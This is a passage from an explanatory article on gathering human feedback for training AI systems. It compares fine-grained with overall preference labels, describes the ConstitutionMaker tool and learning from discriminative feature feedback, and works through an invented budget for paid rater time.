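Across four real tasks, three of which used criteria fixed in advance, robots trained on finer labels succeeded 75% of the time on average. Those trained on a similar number of overall preference labels succeeded 34% of the time. The next best method, which imitated successful attempts, reached 37%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials per task, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. The advantage was less clear in simulation. On a task of putting two objects in the right boxes, the success rates were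 84% and 79%, a difference within the margin of error.

The researchers also looked at when the reward rose during one of the robot's attempts to set a table. The separate scores rose around the moments when the robot placed the relevant item. The overall reward jumped near the end, when nothing important was happening, so the model trained on overall preferences had rewarded the wrong moment.

Separate judgments were about 1.85 times faster per label, because annotators could make several after watching the videos once. With about five labels per pair, this implies that each pair took around 2.7 times as long as a single verdict. Single verdicts may therefore suit a developer who needs many different pairs, but asking several questions about each pair gives more information per hour about what was wrong.

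### When the rater doesn't know the reason

People can dislike a reply without being able to explain why. In *ConstitutionMaker*, Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) built a tool to help. It shows three chatbot replies and lets the user praise, criticize or rewrite any of them. For praise or criticism, it suggests three possible reasons, and the user can pick one or write another. A language model then turns the feedback into a principle, which the chatbot receives as an instruction.

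Fourteen people at a large technology company spent 20 minutes with this tool and 20 minutes with a simpler version in which they wrote the principles themselves. Twelve preferred the full tool. They produced an average of 6.78 principles with the full tool and 4.42 with the simpler one, and rated the mental effort at 3.0 and 5.21 respectively on a seven-point scale. The study measured participants' impressions of how well the principles worked, not how the chatbot performed with new users.

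Of the 95 principles written with the full tool, participants wrote 40 through praise, 28 through criticism, 14 by hand and only 13 through rewriting, which they found cumbersome. They accepted a suggested reason for 37 of the 40 pieces of praise but only 8 of the 28 criticisms. Suggestions may therefore save less effort for criticism, the kind of feedback needed to explain a thumbs-down.

A suggested reason can also replace the real one. One participant disliked a reply about pizzerias but couldn't say why, so he chose the tool's suggestion that the reply had ignored the other restaurants. He later described it as "at least one of many potential reasons". The suggestion was plausible, but neither he nor the researchers could confirm that it was why he disliked the reply.

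Some principles were also too narrow. One participant liked that a travel chatbot asked questions before making suggestions, and picked a reason that mentioned his budget. The chatbot then asked only about budgets. Other participants wrote conflicting principles, such as one requiring at least ten recommendations and another requiring exactly one.

### One distinguishing feature per mistake

A teacher can give a reason without reviewing a list of rules or searching for every fault. In *discriminative feature feedback*, the teacher names one feature each time the learning program makes a mistake. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, describe the procedure, which dates from 2018:

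1. A new example arrives.
2. The program predicts its label and cites an earlier example with that label as an explanation.
3. If the prediction is right, the teacher gives no feedback.
4. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and a feature that the new example has and the earlier one lacks.

For instance, the program might predict that a user will accept "Take 400 mg" because the user earlier accepted "Take 200 to 400 mg with food, but not if you have had an ulcer." The user rejects the new reply and says, "It gives a dose without a caveat." The accepted reply serves as a contrast example, and the user names the difference that matters.

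The theory assumes that all examples fall into m groups, that every example in a group has the same label, and that a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. The program uses the label of the first example as its default. For each of the other m − 1 groups, it makes at most one mistake before it creates a rule and at most m − 1 more while refining that rule, because every correction excludes a whole group. It therefore makes at most m(m − 1) mistakes. If acceptable replies form one group and the four kinds of faulty reply form four more, the limit is 5 × 4 = 20 mistakes.

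Unlike the number of labels that elimination needed, this limit doesn't depend on how many features a reply could have.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives a smaller limit for a related case. If R groups are each defined by at most M features and everything else has a default label, the best program makes at most R × M mistakes. If acceptable replies are the default and each of the four faults is a single feature, the limit is 4. The program can predict that replies are acceptable until someone names a fault, and each fault has to be named only once. For Sparrow's 23 rules, the limit would be 23 if each violation were a single feature.

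Bar Oz and colleagues also construct a problem that a program can learn after one mistake with feature feedback, although no program can guarantee a finite limit on its mistakes from labels alone. In practice, though, the program must recognize the feature in new replies. It can easily check whether a reply gives a dose without a caveat, but if the feedback is "this talks down to me," it must still learn to recognize condescension.

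The teacher can also be wrong. A user might say "too long" about a reply when the real problem was a missing caveat. If the program treats every correction as true, it needs more groups to fit the errors. Dasgupta and Sabato give a case in which a model needs one group if it allows exceptions but at least d + 1 if it doesn't, where d is the number of available features.

Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, limits this damage by deleting any rule that collects m conditions, which is more than a sound rule could need. If the teacher departs from the correct labels or features at most k times, the program makes no more than

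m(m − 1) + mk

mistakes. In the five-group example, three wrong corrections raise the limit from 20 to 35, so each can cost up to five further mistakes. Sabato also proves that if examples arrive at random, the program's mistake rate can eventually fall to the teacher's error rate. Bar Oz and colleagues show that no such guarantee holds for every kind of teacher, even when the problem is easy to learn from a perfect one. A wrong reason can do lasting harm, so asking for reasons pays only if people usually give the right ones.

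### Spending 100 hours of rater time

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more labels and more detailed ones. In an example with invented numbers, the developer has 100 hours of paid rater time. Reading a reply and giving a verdict takes 60 seconds, and answering questions about the four ibuprofen rules takes another 60. Raters reject a quarter of the replies.

A program guesses which broken rule led to each rejection. In 40% of rejections, one fault stands out, and the guess is right 90% of the time. The other 60% are unclear, and the guess is right only 40% of the time. Asking the rater gives the right rule 90% of the time in both groups.

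If the developer asks about the rules only when a rejection is unclear, the questions apply to 0.25 × 0.6 = 15% of replies. The average time per reply is then 60 + 0.15 × 60 = 69 seconds, and 100 hours covers 360,000 / 69 ≈ 5,217 replies.

| Plan | Replies judged | Rejections | Right rule found | Wrong rule found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 6,000 | 1,500 | 900 | 600 |
| Four rule questions for every reply | 3,000 | 750 | 675 | 75 |
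| Rule questions for unclear rejections only | 5,217 | 1,304 | 1,174 | 130 |

Asking selectively finds the largest number of correct reasons, and its attributions are as accurate as those from checking every reply. It finds more correct reasons than collecting verdicts alone until the four questions take more than 200 seconds. Collecting verdicts alone is best for a developer who only wants to know how often raters reject replies, because raters can judge more replies in the same time, which makes the estimate more precise.

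Under the selective plan, however, nobody checks the replies that raters accept. At the rates invented for the first thumbs-down example, about 15% of accepted replies, or nearly 600 of 3,913, would contain a false claim that didn't bother the reader. To find some of these claims, the developer could also ask the rule questions about a random tenth of accepted replies. The budget would then cover 4,898 replies and yield about 1,102 correct reasons, still more than the other plans. A language-model judge could do some of this checking more cheaply, but judges are also weakest on factual accuracy.

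The program may also give a wrong reason without flagging the rejection as unclear. If replies without caveats usually open with "Quick answer:", for example, it might attribute every such rejection to the opening. If it is right only half the time when one fault seems to stand out, the selective plan produces 965 correct reasons and 339 wrong ones, and 261 of the wrong ones are in cases that no rater checks. Some of the random checks should therefore go to rejections that look clear.

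Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, use a similar principle to build preference data. They test a reward model on pairs that people have labeled, then retrieve similar pairs for language models to label, using the human labels as examples. If the reward model got a pair wrong, they retrieve eight similar ones. If it gave the correct choice a probability p above one half, they retrieve 8(1 − p), rounded up, which means four pairs for a probability of 0.6 and one for 0.95. This directs more labeling toward pairs where the reward model is wrong or unsure which reply is better. A developer who wants to know which rule was broken would have to direct labeling toward pairs where the rule is uncertain, since a reward model can be sure that a reply is bad without identifying the rule it broke.

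When the verdicts come from users, the developer pays nothing for them, so paid raters could spend all 100 hours on unclear rejections and, at 120 seconds each, examine 3,000 of them. But these raters can only report which rules a reply broke, not which violation made the user click. The product would have to ask the user that, preferably with one short question and only when the answer would identify the violation. "Was it the missing safety warning?" takes far less effort to answer than highlighting a reply, but a leading question like this may suggest a reason the user didn't have.
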